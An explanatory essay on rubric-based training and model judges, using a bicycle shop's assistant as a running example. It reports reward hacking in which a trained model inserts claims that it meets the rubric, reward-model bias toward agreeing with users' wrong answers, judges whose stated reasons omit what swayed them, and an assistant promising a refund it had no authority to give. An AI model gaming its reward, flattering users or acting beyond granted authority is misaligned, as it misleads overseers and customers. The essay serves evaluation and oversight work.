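Training on rubric scores can lead a model to add claims that its response meets the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model first imitated responses that a larger model had written with the rubric in view, then trained on rubric scores. By step 600, 75.2% of its responses to science questions contained phrases about their own correctness, structure or compliance. One response that earned full marks ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." When the researchers had the same judge regrade those responses without giving credit for bare claims, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

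A better judge wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric may also leave things out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the judge's errors from the rubric's omissions. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical questions, the share of its newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

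The trained model's responses were worse in ways the rubric barely covered. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but relevance fell by 1.10 and concision by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. No person rated these responses, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with what the rubrics rewarded.

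### Biases in reward models

Developers often train on reward models instead of rubric scores, but reward models have persistent biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* tested five, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. They penalised expressions of doubt and tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, they favoured that answer 24% to 63% of the time.

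Training on such a reward could produce an assistant that agrees when a customer writes, "The 700x32 will fit, won't it?" Every reward model also favoured some positions in a list of answers, and its rewards rose or fell slightly the more a response resembled the writing of particular language models.

The researchers tried to remove each bias from inside the reward model. For hedging, they averaged the model's internal representations of hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the difference to get a direction, p. They then replaced each representation h with h − (p·h)p, which deletes the part along p. The method reduced the biases for length, hedging and position, and combining all three corrections lowered average accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. It failed for agreement with the user, because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong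 suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The best-supported safeguard is a second judge that isn't used in training. In the runs with a weak training judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that judge's scores never showed when to stop, while scores from a panel not used in training peaked midway. The shop could train with a cheap judge and regularly have a stronger one from another company score a sample. If the two judges' scores diverge, the shop should go back to an earlier version.

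An unseen judge with the same rubric can't detect what the rubric omits, so the shop should also have it choose the better reply overall, without the rubric. If staff use the unseen judge's score to choose among dozens of versions, that score also becomes a target, so the shop should keep some conversations for a single comparison at the end.

**Holding out criteria** makes it harder for a model to rely on one shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested a mild form of this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step. The table shows the average scores Claude gave the 8B model late in training.

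| Criteria left out at each step | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Leaving out some of the criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with none left out. On medical questions, leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none. Criteria that reward the same habit should be dropped together. If two of them are each dropped independently half the time, at least one stays in place 75% of the time. The method always kept at least three criteria, so the shop could drop only one of its four at a time. The shop would get more from the method with a longer list of specific criteria.

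**Separate rubrics** for training and measurement help test whether a model has improved on more than the items it was trained on. Gunjal and colleagues trained on rubrics written by a model and tested on ones written by physicians. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, HealthBench's independent rubrics also exposed the problem with the weak judge. The model's score on them peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. But two rubrics can miss the same fault. HealthBench also gives about three quarters of its weight to including things, so it may not penalise padding much either.

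The shop can also make the training rubric harder to exploit. It can require the judge to cite an evidence span for each content criterion, as the independent judge in *OPD Before RL* had to, which makes it harder to earn credit for bare claims. A program could check claims about tyre sizes and delivery against the shop's records. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining automatic checks with rubric scores worked better than using either alone.

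**Fresh human ratings** have the least direct evidence behind them, because these training studies mostly used model judges and automatic checks for their main results, but the argument for them is still strong. OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's frequent references to goblins as soon as they began testing it in the company's coding tool, and a rubric without a criterion about goblins would have missed them. Old ratings aren't enough, even for checking the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

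The shop could have staff compare 50 pairs of replies from before and after training, in random order and without knowing which is which. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the new assistant won at least 33 of the 50. Staff should also write down anything odd, since the next shortcut may be one that nobody has listed.

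## Why should a score count as evidence and not as permission?

The bicycle shop would be wrong to treat a score as permission to send a reply, take an action or release a new version. Even with a perfect judge, none of the four criteria measures whether the shop has authorized these things. The shop would be making this mistake if it sent every reply that scored above 0.8 without further checks, or let the assistant offer any refund as long as the offer scored well.

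### What the criteria leave out

Suppose a customer writes, "I've ridden on the new tyre for a week and I don't like it. Can I have my £38 back?" Under the shop's rules, only the manager can approve a refund on a used tyre. The assistant answers, "Yes, we'll refund the £38. I don't know yet which day your bank will show it." The reply is relevant, plain, courteous and brief, and it admits what it doesn't know. It could score 1 on all four criteria, even though the assistant had no authority to promise the refund.

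*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) sets out what authority requires when an AI agent acts. When the action takes effect, somebody's approval must still be in force, the facts behind it must still hold, and any required earlier steps must be complete. The approval must also cover exactly this action and the way the agent carries it out. For the refund, the manager must have approved £38 for this order and not changed her mind since. A judge can't check any of this from the wording of the reply.

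The shop could add a fifth criterion for whether the manager approved the refund, but the judge would need the refund rules and the approval record. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested how much such material matters by having three judges check claims with and without the sources. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best judge without the sources scored 0.587, and the worst with them scored 0.775. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more didn't make up for the missing sources.

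Even a well-informed judge can misread the limits of an approval. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that human labels matched 97% of the automated authorisation judgements in a validation sample, but warns that a judge may accept something a person would consider out of scope. When a judge correctly finds a manager's approval, it is only reporting permission that the manager gave.

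A high score on one question can also be weak evidence about a closely related one. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate whether explanations of a denied request gave the correct reasons. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations whose advice would get the request allowed from those whose advice wouldn't. When the researchers asked one of the judges whether the advice would work, its ratings separated the two groups almost perfectly.

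### A good average can hide bad replies

Suppose the shop limits the judge to questions it can answer. As in the earlier example, it passes 80% of replies, including 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The pass-rate correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also recommends, puts the true share of good replies, π, at 83.3%. The share of bad replies among those that pass is then

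(1 − π)f / q = 0.167 × 0.30 / 0.80 = 6.25%

where f is the share of bad replies that the judge passes and q is its overall pass rate. Out of 10,000 replies, the judge passes 8,000, and 500 of those are bad. Nothing in the calculation shows which 500 they are.

A pass from a more lenient judge is almost no evidence that a reply is good. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. They accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. If the shop's judge had those error rates, at least 13% of passed replies would be bad, compared with 16.7% of all replies. This leniency is common but not universal. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of respect for human rights, three of the four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, while the fourth, ChatGPT, did the opposite.

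Knowing which individual scores to trust would help the shop. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) propose giving each score a range that should contain the human rating at least 90% of the time. They tested this on news summaries rated from 1 to 5. The range for relevance covered about three of the five levels on average, so a score of 4 might correspond to a human rating anywhere from 3 to 5. The range for fluency covered nearly all five.

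Gupta and Kumar suggest trusting scores with narrow ranges and having people review those with the widest. Their evidence that this would catch the judge's errors is weak. Wider ranges went with larger errors when all the criteria were pooled (rank correlation 0.58), but not for relevance alone (−0.01). This isn't surprising, because their formula gives the same range to every reply that gets the same score from the same judge. The ranges can therefore identify an unreliable criterion but not the replies that are hard to score.

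### When judges share a blind spot

Other judges may also miss the 500 bad replies, because language models, including the assistant and its judge, often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. If the assistant wrongly says that a 700x32 tyre fits a particular rim, a judge that makes the same mistake will probably accept the claim.

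Using more judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

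Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

Unanimous agreement among nine judges doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 290 of those (90.9%) and wrong on the other 29. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the items were ambiguous enough for people to disagree, so a few of the 29 may not be clear errors.

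*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found a similar pattern in rubric scores, including those for dialogue. On all seven collections with graded criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Passing a cheap judge's uncertain verdicts to a second model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, and more expensive models repeated the same errors. The shop should therefore treat the judges' disagreement as a reason to look at a reply, but shouldn't take their agreement as proof that the reply is good.

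### A record that staff can inspect

If a score is evidence, somebody has to be able to examine it. A bare 0.9 in a spreadsheet doesn't allow this, so the shop should keep a record of how each score came about. Suppose it has added a criterion for authorisation but forgot to give the judge the refund rules. The record for the refund offer could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry | What staff can learn from it |
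|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The conversation and every document the judge received | The judge never received the refund rules |
| Rubric version | v1.2, with its hash | Which other scores are comparable |
| Scores | Relevance 1, voice 1, concision 1, acknowledged uncertainty 1 | Good wording explains the high total |
| Evidence span | "I don't know yet which day your bank will show it" | Which words earned the mark for acknowledged uncertainty |
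| Reason | "Identifies the open date" | The judge considered the date but not the refund itself |
| Abstention | Authorisation: cannot assess | The total leaves out the question that matters most |
| Disagreement | A second judge gave 0 for acknowledged uncertainty because the refund was not settled | This reply needs a person's attention |
| Human correction | Manager: "Not allowed, the tyre is used" | The judge's scores missed a serious fault |

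The record should also name the person or rule that allowed the reply to go out, separately from the scores. Otherwise, a later reader might assume that the scores authorised the reply. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, also makes its log tamper-evident, so nobody can quietly change an entry after a complaint.

Developers should record human corrections alongside the judge's scores instead of overwriting them. Pydantic's *LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a software company that sells monitoring tools, recommends this so that developers can use the corrections to audit the judge. It also advises them to reread the rubric before paying for a bigger judge.

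Staff need to check some passes as well as failures, since the 500 bad replies are all among the passes. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), researchers checked 272 of the results their judges had scored, a random 20%, and confirmed 261 of the scores (96%). The other 11 scores were off by one step, usually because the judge was too strict. This is a good result for model judges, though the researchers compared each item with the judge's recorded verdict, which may have influenced them. If the shop checked a random 50 of its 8,000 passes, it would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one bad reply.

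### Is the stated reason the real one?

The judge's written reason is the most readable part of the record and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. A language model can write a fluent justification that leaves out what actually changed its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the test that Turpin and colleagues used to establish this in 2023. The researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher checks whether its written reasoning mentions the hint, and often it doesn't.

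A model judge's explanation can also leave out what influenced its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o pairs of answers labelled with invented dates. It chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Its explanations never mentioned the dates and instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

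*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a follow-up with six judges, found a few exceptions. On factual questions, the date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's explanations and 57% of Qwen3's, but swapping the labels still shifted their choices by more than 30 percentage points. An irrelevant influence can therefore affect a judge's choice even when the judge's explanation mentions it. On creative writing, swapping the labels shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and none of its explanations mentioned them. These judges are all old models by now.

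Newer models still leave things out of their written reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 reasoning models, some of them very large. Signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, appeared either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. When their answers followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to follow it if the signs came through a tool than if they came in the message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. These models were answering questions, not judging replies, but the shop's judge will also read records supplied by software. A note that a customer "complains a lot" might lower a score without appearing in the judge's stated reason.

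Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission doesn't make an explanation false, since any short account of a complicated process leaves things out. When they sampled 16 explanations per question from a small Gemma model, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's suggested answer rose to nearly 90%. But when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting, extra samples made little difference. So a judge's reason may be true, and staff can use it to decide what to check, but they can't assume it is the whole cause of the score.

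Having the judge quote evidence before it scores may make it less easily swayed by a confident tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges on comparing summaries. In one version, the judge first wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, then scored from those notes alone, without changing them. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone moved at most 2% of these judges' verdicts towards it, compared with 4% to 11% for judges that gave a verdict directly. Judges that considered a list of criteria without settling their evidence first did worst, at 8% to 14%. The study reports no confidence intervals, but working in this order costs the shop very little.

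A program can then check that the quotations are genuine, as in RULERS, and requiring citations may also make judges more careful. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required a citation for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. But a genuine quotation doesn't show that the words support the score, that the judge relied on them, or that nothing elsewhere contradicts them. It also doesn't show that the words are true, since a judge can accurately quote "That tyre fits your rim" from a reply that is wrong about the tyre.

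Staff can test whether the cited words affected the score by changing them. If the judge took off half a mark for "dimensionally compatible", staff can replace the phrase with "fits" and score the reply again. If the score stays the same, the phrase probably wasn't the reason, or at least not the only one.

### The case for thresholds

Many developers still make decisions on scores alone, and they have good reasons. Using a model as a judge is cheap. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-5.6 Luna returned about 5,000 verdicts for less than $2. A staff member who took one minute per reply would need 133 hours to read 8,000 replies. A threshold also applies the same rule at all times.

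*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a company's conversational assistant whose releases depended on five thresholds, including 80% for completed tasks and 95% for safety tests. A version that met all five could go live, one that narrowly missed went to the engineers, and one that fell below 70% of any target was rejected. Over 38 test runs, this process rejected two seriously faulty versions, which was useful. But the paper is a single-author case study of one assistant, so it can't show how many faults went undetected.

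Most of those thresholds applied to measures such as response time and whether answers cited sources, not to a judge's rating of the text. A model judge that read only the replies agreed with the system's verdicts barely more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.13). It couldn't detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong component, though it did find content faults that the other checks had missed. Thresholds also suit releases better than single replies, because a release decision is about average performance.

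Human review is fallible too. On six collections in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters' scores only 51% to 73% of the time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that people defer to apparent authority, overlook misinformation, and may struggle with long or complex outputs. Showing reviewers the judge's verdict can make this worse. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that people under time pressure tend to approve whatever the AI proposes. If a tired employee approves 200 replies in an hour, those approvals may not provide any additional check.

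All this shows that a judge can be at least as accurate as a person, but accuracy doesn't give it authority. The manager has the right to approve a refund even when approving it is a mistake. A judge that predicts the manager's decisions with 99% accuracy still hasn't been given that right.

An owner seems able to authorise replies by setting a score threshold. If the owner decides that any reply about opening hours may go out when it scores at least 0.8, the permission comes from the owner and the score only determines which replies qualify. Shops already let junior staff give small discounts in the same way. But the owner should know the error rate and be able to live with the mistakes. Five hundred clumsy replies about opening hours would be a nuisance, but the same number of wrongly granted £38 refunds would cost £19,000.

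### Blocking a reply or checking the action

LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge* documents a guardrail that checks an assistant's replies before users see them. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 on weighted criteria. If the weighted total is below the threshold (80 by default), the software blocks the reply, unless it is set to send the reply and log the verdict instead.

In the documentation's example, helpfulness, which includes correctness, has a weight of 60% and tone has a weight of 40%. A polite reply with 70 for helpfulness and 100 for tone gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100, or 82, and the guardrail sends it. A curt but correct reply with 100 for helpfulness and 45 for tone gets 78, so the guardrail blocks it even though it is more helpful.

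If the judge fails or returns an unreadable verdict, LiteLLM logs a warning and sends the reply. That is sensible for questions about opening hours, since a fault in the judge shouldn't shut down the assistant. It would be a poor rule for refunds, because an offer would go out unchecked. Even when the judge works, blocking a message that announces a refund doesn't reverse the refund if the assistant has already issued it.

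In an example from InstructorPHP, a programming library, a customer asks for a refund on a broken item, and the assistant replies that it has logged the refund. Fixed checks first examine the list of actions the assistant took and fail the test if it issued a refund, whatever score a model judge would give the reply. Only after these checks does the judge look up the refund policy with a read-only tool and score the reply's quality. The documentation says that a judge's verdict is "not a security property". Text in a reply can sway the judge, but it can't alter a fixed check on the assistant's actions.

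The example also shows why staff should read the judge's reason along with the score. The judge checks whether the reply makes clear that the shop will verify the customer's eligibility. Its reason is that the reply never mentions verification, yet it gives a score of 0.55, which passes the 0.5 threshold. The library's developers scripted these outputs for the demonstration, so they aren't evidence about real judges, but a real score could contradict its reason in the same way.

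In live use, the fixed check has to run before the refund, not afterwards as in a test. The shop's payment software could block any refund on a used tyre unless it finds the manager's current approval for that order and amount. VeriWeave Govern follows the same principle. It doesn't need a language model to make its final decision, a rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and it sends unfamiliar actions to a person.

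Fixed checks have limits too, because they enforce only written rules and depend on accurate records. The payment software would also miss a promise made in words, such as "we'll refund the £38". The shop could prevent that by having the assistant pass every refund request to the payment software and letting only that software write the confirmation.

### Sending low scores to review

As a middle course between ignoring and obeying the scores, the shop could have a person review low-scoring replies without treating a high score as permission for anything. The table compares this option with logging and blocking for the 10,000 replies in the earlier example, 1,667 of which are bad. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

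| What a low score does | Bad replies that reach customers | Effect on good replies | Replies for staff to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the verdict | 1,667 | None | None before sending |
| Blocks the reply | 500 | 833 never arrive | None |
| Sends the reply to review | 500 | 833 arrive late | 2,000 |

Review keeps the benefit of blocking without losing good replies, but it takes a lot of time, and 42% of the replies staff read have nothing wrong with them. Logging is a good way to start because it lets the shop measure the judge's error rates before the judge affects customers.

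Replies that score well go out unread, but whether the score acts as permission depends on what the shop would do without a judge. If routine replies would go out unread anyway, the judge can only hold some of them back, and a high score adds no permission. If the manager used to read every refund offer and stops because the scores are high, the scores are being used as permission. High-scoring refund offers should therefore still go through the payment software and, where the rules require it, to the manager.

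Letting the assistant rewrite low-scoring replies would save staff time, but it can make the replies worse. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the system to revise without feedback, the share rose to 87%. Similarly, feedback from a judge without the courier's records could lead the assistant to replace a correct statement of doubt with a false promise.

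Review takes more staff time when the judge wrongly marks down honest doubt, as older judges did on EMBER. Suppose 1,000 replies correctly tell customers that the courier hasn't confirmed a date. If the judge fails 10% of them, the same rate as for other good replies, staff have 100 to read. If it fails 30%, they have 300, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. The honest replies wait in a queue, while a confident false promise that scores well reaches the customer at once. Reviewers in a hurry may even delete the doubt because of the low score. If the shop later trains the assistant on the edited replies, it will learn to promise dates the courier hasn't confirmed.

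The shop can lessen this problem by holding a reply only when the judge identifies a specific fault and quotes it, not because the total score is low. It can also compare how often reviewers release held replies that express doubt and held replies that don't. If they release a much larger share of those that express doubt, the judge is probably biased against it. If the courier's record shows no confirmed delivery date and the judge objects only to the sentence that tells the customer so, a program can release the reply immediately, without a reviewer.
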